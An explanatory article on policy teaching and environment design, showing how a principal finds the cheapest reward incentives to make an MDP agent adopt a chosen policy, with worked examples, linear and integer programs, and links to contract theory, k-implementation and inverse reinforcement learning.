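# Policy Teaching and Environment Design: How a Principal Induces an Agent to Adopt a Desired Policy

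## The principal, the agent and the decision process

Policy teaching is the problem of using rewards to steer someone else's sequence of decisions when giving orders is not possible. The principal wants a certain pattern of behaviour, but the agent acts on its own preferences. The principal attaches extra rewards to some situations or actions, the agent works out what is now best for itself, and the principal succeeds if the agent then behaves as the principal wanted. Examples include a teacher who gives gold stars for correct homework and a firm that offers a discount to win a purchase.

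Computer scientists at Harvard first formulated the problem mathematically in two papers from 2008. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) covers the case where the principal assigns its own value to every situation and seeks the behaviour worth most to it among those it can induce with the incentives available to it. A companion paper, *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (2008), covers the simpler case where the principal has already settled on one behaviour. Both use the term "interested party" for the principal.

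The two authors presented policy teaching as a first instance of environment design, the general problem of making limited changes to an agent's surroundings so that its own decisions serve the principal. The principal might change, for example, the rewards, the available actions or the physical layout. In *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, Zhang, Chen and Parkes take the agent as given, because it is a person with settled habits or a robot with fixed hardware, and design the environment around it. Most artificial intelligence researchers instead design an agent for a given environment.

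### Markov decision processes

The 2008 papers describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice under uncertainty. An MDP has five parts. The states are the situations the agent can be in, and the actions are what it can do there. The transition function P(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ in the next period. The reward function R(s) gives the value the agent places on a period spent in state s. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each period it has to wait. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 due two periods from now counts as 0.25 today.

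"Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. If earlier events also matter, the modeller has to include them in the definition of the state.

A policy π is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state, including states the agent would never reach by following the rule. The value function V^π(s) measures how good a policy is for the agent from state s onwards, as the expected sum of all discounted rewards:

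V^π(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s, π(s), s′) V^π(s′), summing over the possible next states s′.

This looks circular, since values stand on both sides. For a fixed policy, though, it is just a set of linear equations, one for each state, and it has exactly one solution. The Q function answers a slightly different question, namely what the agent gets if it takes some action a now and follows π from the next period on:

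Q^π(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V^π(s′).

A policy is optimal when, in every state, it chooses the action with the highest Q value. To induce a policy, the principal has to raise the Q value of the action that policy chooses in each state above those of the other actions.

### A child on the way home

Zhang and Parkes tested their method on a simulated child walking home from school across a grid of streets. The child enjoys the park, dislikes the road and gets some reward from being home. Without an added incentive, the child in their illustration walks to the park and stays there. The parents are willing to offer a limited incentive to get the child home, preferably without a stop on the way.

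A simplified version of the story can be solved by hand. The child starts at School and goes either to the Park or Home. The child enjoys the first visit to the Park more than staying there afterwards, so the model has two Park states, one for the first visit and one for the time after it.

| State | Child's reward | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| School | 0 | go to the Park, go Home |
| Park, first visit | 3 | linger, go Home |
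| Park, lingering | 1 each period | linger, go Home |
| Home | 1, once | none; the process ends |

All moves are certain and the discount factor is 0.5. The problem is easiest to solve backwards. Home is worth 1. A child who lingers for ever receives 1 each period, so the value x of lingering satisfies x = 1 + 0.5x, which gives x = 2. Leaving from the lingering state is worth 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, so the child stays. On the first visit to the Park, staying is worth 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 and leaving is worth 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5, so the child stays there too. At School, going to the Park is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 and going Home is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The unpaid child therefore goes to the Park and lingers for ever.

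The child chooses between two actions in each of three states, which gives eight policies. Some of these differ only in states the child never reaches from School, so the eight policies produce four distinct behaviours from there.

| Behaviour | Child's value from School |
|---|---|
| Park, then linger for ever | 2 |
| Park, linger one period, then Home | 1.875 |
| Park, then Home at once | 1.75 |
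| straight Home | 0.5 |

The parents must make up a gap of 0.25 to get the child to come home after one visit to the Park, but at least 1.5 to get the child to skip the Park. Lingering beats going Home at any discount factor, because the Park gives a reward of 1 every period and Home gives it only once, but the advantage grows with the child's patience. Lingering is worth 2 at γ = 0.5 and 10 at γ = 0.9, while being Home is worth 1 at both, so the parents would have to offer a far larger incentive to the more patient child.

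### What the principal may offer

The principal influences the agent through an incentive function Δ, which adds an extra reward to each state. Once the principal announces Δ, the agent plans as if its reward were R + Δ. Zhang and Parkes call an incentive function admissible if it meets two conditions. First, Δ(s) is never negative, which rules out punishments. Second, the expected discounted sum of payments, from the start state while the agent follows the policy in question, does not exceed a budget Dmax. The principal computes this sum as the agent computes value, with Δ in place of R. Their value-based paper also limits the payment in any single state. A policy is teachable if some admissible incentive function makes it optimal for the agent.

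Suppose the parents promise 0.4 for arriving Home. If the child visits the Park once and then goes Home, the payment comes two periods after School and has a discounted cost of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. If the child goes straight Home, the cost is 0.2. If the child lingers forever, the cost is zero. The child would choose to linger, because lingering is still worth 2 and Home would be worth 1.4. The cost of an offer depends on the behaviour that follows it, which is why the 2008 definition makes an incentive admissible with respect to a particular policy.

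Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, use essentially the same model but limit the sum of all bonuses offered, whether or not the agent collects them. The promise of 0.4 therefore always uses 0.4 of the budget. A bonus of 10 in a state that the agent reaches one time in a thousand adds only 0.01 to the expected payment but 10 to the sum of offers. Limiting the expected payment suits a principal who pays on delivery, while limiting the sum of offers is closer to the position of one who must set the money aside in advance. Results proved under one definition do not automatically carry over to the other, though Ben-Porat and colleagues report that their methods also work with a limit on realised payments.

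Which policies the principal can induce also depends on whether payments attach to states or to state-action pairs. Zhang and Parkes mostly use states, and they point out in a footnote that some policies then cannot be induced, at least if the agent must strictly prefer them. Their example has two states and the actions "stay" and "move". Staying is best in both states only if each is worth at least as much as the other, so the two must be worth the same and the agent is indifferent between staying and moving.

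The child's problem has the same limitation. From both Park states the child chooses between the same two destinations, lingering and Home, so payments on states cannot make lingering the better choice after the first visit and Home the better choice one period later. The parents can therefore never strictly induce the policy "linger once, then go Home" by paying for states. If they can pay for a particular action in a particular state, 0.6 for leaving the Park from the lingering state is enough. Zhang and Parkes note that, with payments of that kind, every policy has some reward function that strictly supports it, although the budget may still rule the policy out.

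### What the model assumes about the agent

The definitions depend on seven assumptions. Two are technical assumptions that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent's rewards lie within known bounds. The other five are more important and concern how the agent behaves and what the principal can see.

The agent plans optimally, finding the best policy for R + Δ whatever incentives it faces. Zhang and Parkes call this assumption "quite fundamental", but they interpret it loosely. The agent may take time to adjust and need not understand its own preferences, as long as it eventually behaves like an optimal planner. A simulation in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) gives some support to this interpretation. The agent there wants to reach a goal quickly and ignores the pollution it causes, which harms the principal. It does no planning at the outset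 and learns by Q-learning, which estimates Q values by trial and error. When the principal offered a flat subsidy for taking a detour, the agent chose the detour increasingly often and early, and pollution fell. This is a single illustrative case with a deliberately simple subsidy, so it shows only that a learner can gradually reach the policy a planner would have adopted at once.

The principal observes the agent's policy. Taken literally, this is a strong assumption, because a policy covers states the agent never enters. For example, parents whose child always goes straight home cannot see what the child would do in the Park. Zhang and Parkes suggest that a principal who sees only samples of the agent's path could use them to estimate the reward function.

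The agent's reward is stable. The child who liked the Park last week likes it just as much this week, even if paid to leave.

Payments add to the agent's reward, an assumption economists call quasilinear preferences. A payment of 0.4 is worth 0.4 to the agent in every state, however much it has already received, and the agent does not resent the offer. The assumption also puts money and enjoyment on one scale, so the absolute size of the agent's rewards matters. Zhang and Parkes give the example of a car buyer. A principal who has learned only the relative strength of the buyer's preferences might offer a five-dollar discount, which is too small to change the purchase.

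Finally, the agent ignores how its present behaviour affects the incentives the principal will offer next time. The 2008 papers call it "myopically rational", which is slightly misleading because the agent looks ahead without limit within the decision process. A child who realises that turning down 0.4 this week may bring an offer of 1.2 next week has a reason to stay in the Park, and the model leaves that reason out. This assumption matters little when the principal knows the agent's reward and makes one lasting offer, but it becomes a real restriction once the principal tries to learn the reward by making a series of offers.

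Zhang and Parkes concede that the assumptions of planning, stability and myopia are hard to satisfy, but argue that mild violations do no great harm. A follow-up by Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*, extends the method to partial observations and strategic agents. More recent work such as *Learning to Lead* (2025) drops the myopia assumption and studies a principal facing an agent that has private information and takes later rounds into account. The motivating examples in the 2008 papers are mostly people, such as students, shoppers and website users, and people violate several of these assumptions at once, and more than mildly.

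### Relatives in economics and optimisation

The terms "principal" and "agent" come from economists, who have studied conflicts between the two since the 1970s. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) describes the standard version, the hidden-action model, and credits it to Holmström in 1979 and to Grossman and Hart in 1983. The agent picks one of several actions, each with a cost to itself, and chance then produces an outcome whose probabilities depend on the action. The principal benefits from the outcome while the agent bears the cost, a mismatch that economists call moral hazard. Because the principal sees the outcome but not the action, it has to write a contract that ties payments to outcomes. Parents are in this position when they cannot watch their child's route home and can only check the child's shoes for mud, which makes a visit to the Park more likely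 but does not prove one.

Policy teaching in its original form avoids that difficulty by assuming that the principal observes what the agent does. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) allows for contracts that pay for actions directly, but describes the case of unobserved actions as more challenging and realistic. Zhang and Parkes note that principal-agent theory deals largely with simpler environments and with agents whose preferences the principal knows. Policy teaching gives the agent a sequential decision problem and allows its reward to be unknown to the principal. Zhang and colleagues add that the principal in their setting can learn from repeated interactions with the agent and can change things other than money. Policy teaching and contract theory share the ban on punishments, which contract theorists call limited liability.

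Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with writing the rules of an interaction, such as an auction, so that self-interested participants produce a good result. Its central difficulty is private information, so participants report their preferences and a centre uses the reports to decide the outcome. In the family example, the child would state how much the Park is worth and the parents would then decide where the child goes, under rules that make honesty the child's best choice. In policy teaching, the parents decide only the payments. The child chooses where to go, and the parents infer its preferences from those choices instead of from reports. Zhang and Parkes defend this arrangement on practical grounds, arguing that a principal that cannot impose actions on an agent has little reason to think it can make the agent answer a burdensome series of questions. *The Complexity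 of Contracts* (2020) makes a similar distinction between mechanism design and the hidden-action problem, where the difficulty is that the agent has no intrinsic interest in the principal's outcome.

The most closely related idea in computer science is k-implementation, which Monderer and Tennenholtz devised for games among several players in *K-Implementation* (first presented in 2003, posted online in 2011). Their interested party can only promise non-negative payments that depend on what the players do, and the players believe the promises. It cannot change the rules, forbid strategies or fine anyone. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that the players avoid dominated strategies, meaning strategies for which some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better.

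Under these conditions a promise can work without costing anything. In the paper's example, two players each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. A player alone on the fast one gets 6, and a player alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the fast provider they get 3 each, and if both choose the slow one, 2 each. The interested party wants to keep them apart. It promises player 1 a payment of 10 if both choose fast, and player 2 a payment of 10 if both choose slow. Fast is now better for player 1 whatever player 2 does (13 against 4, or 6 against 2). Slow is better for player 2 whatever player 1 does (4 against 3, or 12 against 6). So they separate, neither promise falls due, and the interested party pays nothing. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that in a finite game the price of implementing a single outcome z is

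k(z) = Σ max [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(z)],

where the sum runs over the players, the maximum over player i's strategies xᵢ, and z₋ᵢ stands for what the others do at z. Each term is the most that a player could gain by deviating alone. The price is zero exactly when nobody could gain anything, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The price of implementing a set of acceptable outcomes is harder to find. The original proof that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is likely to exist, contained an error, and Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022), in *Game Implementation*, later proved hardness even for two players.

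The promises are free only because there is a second player, whose choice rules out the cases in which payment would be due. A single child walking home has no such counterpart, so the parents must expect to pay. K-implementation also concerns games that are played once and whose payoffs the interested party knows, and it sets no limit on the size of a promise, whereas policy teaching has a budget. Dufton and Larson (2009), in *Multiagent Policy Teaching*, note another difference when there are several agents. In k-implementation each player is paid for its own strategy, whereas in policy teaching the incentives are attached to the states of a shared environment and are the same for every agent that enters them. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026) applies k-implementation to transport and also relies on credible promises.

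Inverse optimisation is the closest field to policy teaching in mathematical form. An ordinary optimisation problem takes an objective and constraints and returns the best decision. The inverse problem is to find an objective, or constraints, that would make a given decision the best. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021), a survey, divides the applications into estimation, where an analyst wants to know what objective explains some observed behaviour, and design, where someone sets prices or incentives to bring a behaviour about. In a standard design application, an authority sets road tolls so that drivers who consider only their own costs take the routes it prefers. When the principal knows the agent's reward, policy teaching is a design problem of this type, as Zhang and colleagues note. Design applications normally assume that the agent's way of deciding is known, so a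 principal who does not know the reward has to estimate and design at the same time. The textbook inverse problem also minimises the change to the objective, whereas a principal with a budget cares about what it will actually pay, and when.

The inverse formulation also raises the question of ties. If the parents pay exactly 1 for reaching Home, Home is worth 2, the same as lingering forever, and the model does not determine which the child will choose from the Park. Buchheim and Duer (2025), in *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs*, distinguish an optimistic version of the problem, in which at least one optimal decision must be the desired one, from a pessimistic version, in which every optimal decision must be. Ben-Porat and colleagues use the optimistic version and let the agent break ties in the principal's favour. Zhang and Parkes use the pessimistic version when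 inducing a chosen policy. They require that policy to beat every alternative by a small strictness margin ε, and a linear program can then find the cheapest payments.

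## Finding the cheapest payments for a chosen policy

Suppose the principal knows the agent's reward and has chosen a target policy. It must then find the cheapest admissible incentive that makes this policy the agent's best. Zhang and Parkes showed that this problem is a linear program, meaning that the quantity to minimise and the constraints involve only weighted sums of the unknowns. Standard software solves such problems efficiently.

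The problem is easy because the principal never has to compare whole policies, even though it must make the chosen policy beat all the others. An agent with 20 states and five actions has 5²⁰ policies, about 95 trillion.

### Which rewards make a policy optimal

A policy π is optimal if the agent can never gain by departing from it once and then returning. In terms of Q values, Q^π(s, π(s)) must be at least Q^π(s, a) for every state s and every other action a. With 20 states and five actions, this takes 80 comparisons.

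If no single departure from π benefits the agent, no series of departures does either. In a finite series, the agent follows π for good after the last departure. That departure is therefore a single one, which gains nothing by assumption, so the agent can drop it without loss. The departure before it is then the last and can be dropped for the same reason, and so on until the agent is simply following π. An infinite series cannot benefit the agent either. Discounting makes the distant future negligible, so if an infinite series were beneficial, a long enough finite part of it would be too.

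Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, used this rule to describe all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour, so they began with an observed policy and looked for rewards that could explain it. The lecture slides by Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a short proof, which starts by writing out both Q values:

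R(s) + γ Σ P(s, π(s), s′) V^π(s′) ≥ R(s) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V^π(s′).

The agent receives R(s) whatever it does in state s, so R(s) cancels, and γ cancels too. The inequality now requires only that the expected value of the next state be at least as high under the policy's action as under any other action.

Matrices make it possible to write this for all states at once. Let P_π be the table whose row s contains the probabilities of the next state when the agent follows π, and P_a the same table for an agent that always takes action a. V^π and R are lists with one number per state. The condition becomes (P_π − P_a)V^π ≥ 0 for every action a. The values in V^π depend on the rewards through the equation V^π = R + γP_πV^π, which rearranges to V^π = (I − γP_π)^(-1)R, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting this gives the IRL constraints:

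(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The inverse matrix equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, so its entries are the expected discounted numbers of visits to each state by an agent following π. Multiplying it by the rewards gives the value of each state, and the first bracket then compares the values of the states that the actions lead to. Once the policy is fixed, everything in front of R is known, so each constraint is linear in the rewards. If the policy were also unknown, the constraints would contain products of unknowns, which is one reason choosing among policies is much harder.

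Many reward functions satisfy the constraints. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies them for every policy, because it gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy to another. Ng and Russell wanted a single plausible explanation of the behaviour, so they had to choose among these rewards. They favoured rewards that separate the observed policy as clearly as possible from the alternatives and, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, added a penalty that pushes the reward towards zero in most states. A principal who knows R does not need such rules of thumb, because the principal starts from R, can only add to it, and wants the cheapest addition that satisfies the constraints.

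### The linear program

The unknowns are the payments Δ(s), one for each state. The principal minimises V_Δ^π(start), the expected discounted payment from the start state when the agent follows the target policy π, subject to these conditions:

- (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1)(R + Δ) ≥ ε, in every state and for every action a other than the target action
- V_Δ^π(start) ≤ Dmax
- Δ(s) ≥ 0 in every state

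The first line contains the IRL constraints for the agent's reward after payment, with the strictness margin ε in place of zero. It leaves out the target action because comparing that action with itself would give 0 ≥ ε, as Dufton and Larson point out.

The spending is linear in the payments because the target policy fixes how often the agent visits each state. If the child follows "Park, then Home", a payment at School has a weight of 1, a payment on the first visit to the Park has a weight of 0.5, and a payment at Home has a weight of 0.25. A payment for lingering has a weight of 0 because a child who follows the policy never lingers, but it still affects the constraints by making lingering more tempting.

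The objective leaves out the principal's expected reward from the agent's behaviour because choosing the policy fixes that reward. The most profitable payments are therefore the cheapest ones. *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this argument for a related model with a finite number of steps, where the principal can compute these payments by working backwards from the last step.

### The child's payments by hand

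In the child's problem, the parents can find the cheapest payments by hand. They pay d when the child arrives Home and nothing elsewhere. A payment at School would cost money without affecting any choice, and for the two policies considered here, a payment in the Park would either be unnecessary or encourage the wrong choice.

The two target policies here are "Park, then Home" and "straight Home", and both leave the Park from either Park state. Home is then worth 1 + d. The lingering state is worth 1 + 0.5(1 + d) = 1.5 + 0.5d, and the first visit to the Park is worth 3 + 0.5(1 + d) = 3.5 + 0.5d. All moves are certain, so each constraint compares the values of two destinations.

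| Where the child chooses | "Park, then Home" | "Straight Home" |
|---|---|---|
| School | 3.5 + 0.5d ≥ 1 + d, so d ≤ 5 | 1 + d ≥ 3.5 + 0.5d, so d ≥ 5 |
| Park, first visit | 1 + d ≥ 1.5 + 0.5d, so d ≥ 1 | d ≥ 1 |
| Park, lingering | d ≥ 1 | d ≥ 1 |

For "Park, then Home", the payment must be between 1 and 5, so the cheapest is just above 1. The child collects it two periods after School, so it costs 0.25. This equals what the child gives up by not lingering (2 − 1.75).

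"Straight Home" takes a payment just above 5, which the child collects after one period, at a cost of 2.5. The child gives up only 1.5, since without payment its best plan is worth 2 and going straight Home is worth 0.5. A payment of 3 is worth 1.5 at School, but it is not enough because the child can also collect it after a visit to the Park. Going straight Home would then be worth 2, and going by way of the Park 2.5. Each unit the parents add at Home raises the value of the direct route by 0.5 and that of the detour by 0.25, so the gap narrows by only 0.25. At d = 5 the child's plan is worth 3, compared with 2 without payment. Of the 2.5 the parents spend, 1.5 makes up for the lost Park and 1 is a surplus for the child, which the parents have to concede because they cannot reward the direct route alone.

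### Why the margin is needed

Without the strictness margin, the program always produces a tie when the target policy costs anything to induce. If the agent strictly preferred the policy everywhere, the principal could reduce the payments slightly and the agent would still follow it, so the payments would not be the cheapest. This is why the child's choice between Home and lingering is tied at a payment of exactly 1.

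Requiring only a strict preference does not work either, because the payment would have to exceed 1 and there is no smallest number above 1. Ben-Porat and colleagues can prove that a cheapest set of bonuses always exists only because their agent breaks ties in the principal's favour. With a fixed ε, the program has a definite answer again. The parents pay 1 + 2ε at Home for "Park, then Home", at a cost of 0.25 + 0.5ε. If ε = 0.01, the payment is 1.02 and the cost is 0.255.

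The margin ε in this program applies to the difference in value between the next states. In their value-based paper, Zhang and Parkes apply it to the difference in Q values, which is smaller by a factor of γ, so the same ε is a slightly stricter requirement there.

A larger margin also partly protects against errors in the estimate of R. A payment of 3 at Home, in the middle of the permitted range, makes the child prefer every target action by a margin of 1, the most that a payment at Home alone can achieve. This raises the cost from 0.25 to 0.75.

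*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) instead breaks ties by spending what is left of the budget. Suppose several policies tie under the current offer, and the principal wants the agent to visit certain states as much as possible. The principal raises the payment in all those states by the same small amount. Among the tied policies, the agent now prefers the one that visits those states most, which is also the one the principal prefers. The raise must fit within the remaining budget and be small enough that no policy that was previously worse for the agent becomes its best choice. The method cannot be used if the whole budget has already been spent.

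### What payments on states cannot do

For some policies, the program has no solution for any positive margin ε. In the example from Zhang and Parkes, where the target policy is to stay in both of two states, the program requires V(1) − V(2) ≥ ε in the first state and V(2) − V(1) ≥ ε in the second. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2ε, which is false regardless of the rewards or the budget.

The obstacle arises because R(s) cancelled. The agent receives a state's payment whichever action it takes there, so the payment can influence a choice only by making some next states more valuable than others. If two actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, payments on states can never make the agent strictly prefer one to the other.

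Payments for particular actions remove this obstacle. Zhang and Parkes's construction assigns the same positive reward to every state-action pair that matches the policy and zero to all others. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) similarly proves that any deterministic policy, in any environment, is the only optimal policy under some reward function. In both results, however, the designer writes the reward from scratch, while the principal has to add to a reward the agent already has.

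A lemma in *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) shows that if a policy is already tied for best, an extra ε for following it at every step makes it the only best policy. An agent that follows the policy collects the ε every time, and an agent that departs from it misses at least one. The discounted cost is ε/(1 − γ), or 2ε in the child's problem, and the principal can make it as small as it likes. Payments for actions can therefore break a tie at almost no cost, but payments on states sometimes cannot break it at all, as when the desired policy is to stay put in both states.

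### Paying for actions to reach a goal

Payments for actions can also be cheaper. *Incentive Design for Temporal Logic Objectives* (Savas, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) bases its method on a quantity called the cost of control. Let V̄(s) be the most the unpaid agent can get from state s, and Q̄(s, a) what it gets if it takes action a first and then does whatever it likes best. The cost of control is V̄(s) − Q̄(s, a) + ε. This is what the agent gives up by taking action a, plus a small margin ε, and is the least the principal can pay to make the action uniquely optimal.

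In the child's problem, going Home from School is worth 0.5 and the best alternative is worth 2, so the parents pay just over 1.5 for that action. The payment at Home cost them 2.5 for the same behaviour. The child cannot collect the new payment after a detour, so the parents don't have to give the child any surplus. No scheme without punishments can be cheaper, since the child can always ignore the offer and get 2 from the Park. To induce "Park, then Home", the parents pay just over 0.5 for leaving the Park on the first visit, which again costs 0.25 when discounted to School.

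Because each payment only makes up for what the agent loses, the value of every state to the agent stays the same, apart from the small margins. Paying in one state therefore hardly changes the payment needed in another. The principal can assign each action its own cost and look for the sequence of actions with the lowest total.

Savas and colleagues use this for a principal that wants the agent to reach one of a set of goal states, by any policy, with the highest possible probability, at the lowest expected cost. The agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead without discounting, carries out the plan and then plans again. The principal knows the agent's reward and planning horizon, and pays for an action only when the agent takes it. The principal can keep the same schedule of offers until the agent reaches a goal state or can no longer reach one, and then withdraw them all.

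The computation takes three linear programs. The first finds the highest probability of reaching the goal. The second finds the lowest expected cost at which the agent can achieve that probability. The third finds the quickest way of doing so at that cost, which removes unnecessary loops. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can circle for free or pay a toll of 1 to reach the goal. The second program may return a policy that chooses each action with probability one half. That policy eventually reaches the goal, but if the principal simplified it by keeping only the free action, the agent would circle for ever.

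All three programs run in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only moderately with the size of the problem. This is consistent with Zhang and Parkes's result that finding the best policy under a budget is NP-hard, because Savas and colleagues set no budget. They first secure the goal and then minimise the cost, so the principal never has to trade one benefit against another under a fixed limit.

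Their first simulation uses a five-by-five grid with random rewards and an agent that looks only one step ahead. Without payments, the agent moves back and forth between two squares and never reaches the target in the opposite corner. The shortest path takes 8 steps and would cost the principal 12. The cheapest takes 10 steps but costs only 9, leaving out the small margins, because it runs through squares where the agent gives up less reward. The 25 per cent saving is specific to this one random grid, but the example shows why a principal should not simply pay for the most direct route.

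The method also handles goals with an order, such as visiting A, then B, then C. The right payment may then depend on how much of the task the agent has completed. An agent that plans several steps ahead has to know how the payments depend on its progress, and this reveals the goal. In one example where moves have random outcomes, the agent can complete the task with probability 0.5, but no offer that hides the goal achieves this. If all moves have certain outcomes, or the agent plans only one step ahead, the principal can keep the goal secret. This interested Savas and colleagues partly because an adversary might want to use incentives without revealing their purpose.

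### When the program has no solution

Sometimes no payments satisfy all the constraints. Standard solvers detect this, as Dufton and Larson note, but the principal cannot tell from an "infeasible" result alone what is wrong.

The budget is the natural constraint to relax first. The program already minimises spending, so the budget serves only to reject the cheapest payments if they are too expensive. Without it, the program returns the lowest cost of inducing the policy. Parents with a budget of 1 would learn that "straight Home" costs 2.5 with payments at Home, and could work out that even paying for the action would cost 1.5, so they need more money or a different target. Any cap on the payment in a single state should be removed at the same time, because a cap of 4 would rule out the payment of 5 at Home however large the budget was. Reducing ε helps only if the principal is short by a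 very small amount.

If the program is still infeasible without a budget or caps, no reward function strictly supports the target policy, as with staying in both states, and more money will not help. This holds when the process never ends and the principal can pay in every state. Adding the same amount to the reward in every state does not change the agent's choices, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number scales every margin by that number. So if some reward function strictly supported the target policy, the principal could scale it up, shift it until it was at least R everywhere, and pay the difference. When no such function exists, the principal has to pay for actions or ask for less.

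The principal can ask for less by leaving the action open in states that do not matter, and Zhang and colleagues extend the method to such partial targets. But simply deleting the constraints for states the agent should never visit is a mistake, because what the agent would do in those states affects how tempting it is to go there. Suppose the parents offer 1.3 for going straight Home from School, assuming that a child who went to the Park would leave at once. Under that assumption, the detour is worth 1.75 to the child and the direct route 1.8. The child would actually linger at the Park, which makes the detour worth 2, so the child goes there.

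Allowing punishments would be a more drastic change. A fine of just over 3 on the first visit to the Park would send the child straight Home, and the parents would pay nothing, since the child would never incur the fine. In the models of poisoning attacks that grew out of policy teaching, the attacker can raise or lower rewards.

A program can also fail because it has to satisfy several agents at once. Dufton and Larson study agents that have different rewards but face the same payments. For a given state and action, the agents' constraints differ only in the constant on one side, so the principal can keep only the tightest constraint, and the program does not grow with the number of agents.

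Suppose one child gets 2 instead of 1 per period from lingering, and another gets only 1.5 instead of 3 from the first visit. To make the first child follow "Park, then Home", the parents must pay just over 3 at Home, at a cost of 0.75. The second child needs just over 1 at Home, at a cost of 0.25, but would skip the Park if the payment exceeded 2. A single offer that works for both must pay 3 at Home and another 0.5 for the first visit to the Park, at a cost of 1 per child. With a budget of 0.9 per child, the parents can teach the policy to either child alone, but not to both with the same offer.

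Dufton and Larson suggest two alternatives. The principal can look for the largest group of agents it can teach together. Their method tests the possible groups one by one, starting with the largest, which soon becomes impractical because the number of groups doubles with each additional agent. Or the principal can accept behaviour similar to the target, for example policies that lead from each state to the same next states with nearly the same probabilities. It then has to decide which of many possible policies is worth inducing, instead of only finding the payments for one.

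## Choosing a policy when the budget is limited

A principal often has no single target policy in mind. Parents want their child home and out of the Park, but they do not know in advance which behaviours their budget can induce. Zhang and Parkes call this problem value-based policy teaching. The principal has its own reward function G(s) and looks for the teachable policy that maximizes V_G, the principal's expected discounted value from the start state.

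Suppose the parents value the child's arrival Home at 4 and each period in the Park at −1. By attaching payments to states, they can strictly induce three behaviours starting from School. The costs below leave out the small extra payments needed to break ties.

| Behaviour | Value to the parents | Cheapest payment | Value minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park, then linger for ever | −1 | 0 | −1 |
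| Park, then Home at once | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| straight Home | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

The highest value the parents can get is −1 with a budget below 0.25, 0.5 with a budget between 0.25 and 2.5, and 2 with a larger budget. Because the value rises in jumps, parents who increase their budget from 0.3 to 2.4 gain nothing.

Zhang and Parkes's definition limits the payments but does not subtract them from the principal's value. If the parents do subtract what they pay, "Park, then Home" is the best choice at any budget that covers it, because switching to "straight Home" adds 1.5 in value but 2.25 in payments. The ranking changes if they pay for the action of going Home from School instead. "Straight Home" then costs only 1.5, which leaves them 0.5 after payment and makes it the better choice.

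### Why a budget makes the problem hard

The linear program for a fixed target policy does not work when the principal must also choose the policy, because the number of visits to each state is then unknown and is multiplied by the payments, which are also unknown. The principal could solve one linear program for each policy, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

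Zhang and Parkes proved that the problem is NP-hard by turning the knapsack problem, which is known to be NP-hard, into a policy teaching problem. In the knapsack problem, a traveller has items of different weights and values and wants to pack the most valuable set that stays within the bag's weight limit.

In the translation, the agent comes to the items one after another and takes or leaves each. Item i has weight cᵢ and value vᵢ. Taking it leads to a state where the agent's reward is −cᵢγ^(−i) and the principal's is vᵢγ^(−i). All other rewards are zero. The agent reaches item i after i periods, so the factor γ^(−i) cancels the discounting. The table shows three items with γ = 0.5.

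| Item | Weight | Value | Agent's reward for taking it | Principal's reward | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | −6 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 5 | −16 | 20 | 16 |
| C | 5 | 6 | −40 | 48 | 40 |

Without payments, the agent takes nothing. To get it to take B, the principal must pay it 16 in two periods, at a discounted cost of 4, which equals B's weight. The budget corresponds to the bag's capacity. With a budget of 7, the principal can afford A and B together, for a value of 9, if the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour. C alone has a value of 6, and A and C together would cost 8, which exceeds the budget. Any method that always finds the best teachable policy would therefore also find the best way to pack the bag.

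Because the agent takes each item whole or not at all, ranking the items by value per unit of weight does not always find the best selection. This ranking puts A first, then B, then C, and gives the right answer with a budget of 7. With a budget of 8 or 9, it chooses A and B, but the best selection is A and C, worth 10, with a budget of 8 and B and C, worth 11, with a budget of 9. A principal who has already decided on a target, such as A and C, avoids this problem and can read the payments from the table.

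Subtracting the payments from the principal's value does not make the budgeted problem easier. Zhang and Parkes use the same construction but give the principal vᵢ + cᵢ for each item, which leaves vᵢ after the payment of cᵢ. They left open how hard the problem is if the principal subtracts its payments and has no budget limit.

This version of the problem is easy if the principal can pay for actions. The cheapest such payments leave the agent as well off as before, so the expected payment equals what the agent gives up by switching policies. The principal's net value is then its own value plus the agent's value before payments, minus a constant. The principal can maximise this by adding the two reward functions and solving an ordinary MDP. In the child's problem, the combined value is 2.5 for "straight Home" and 2.25 for "Park, then Home", which gives the same ranking as before. The open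 question therefore concerns payments on states, where the principal may have to leave the agent a surplus.

### The mixed integer program

Zhang and Parkes solve the budgeted problem with a mixed integer program, a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. For every state s and action a, a variable X(s, a) is 1 if the agent chooses a in s and 0 otherwise. Solving the program determines these variables and the payments together.

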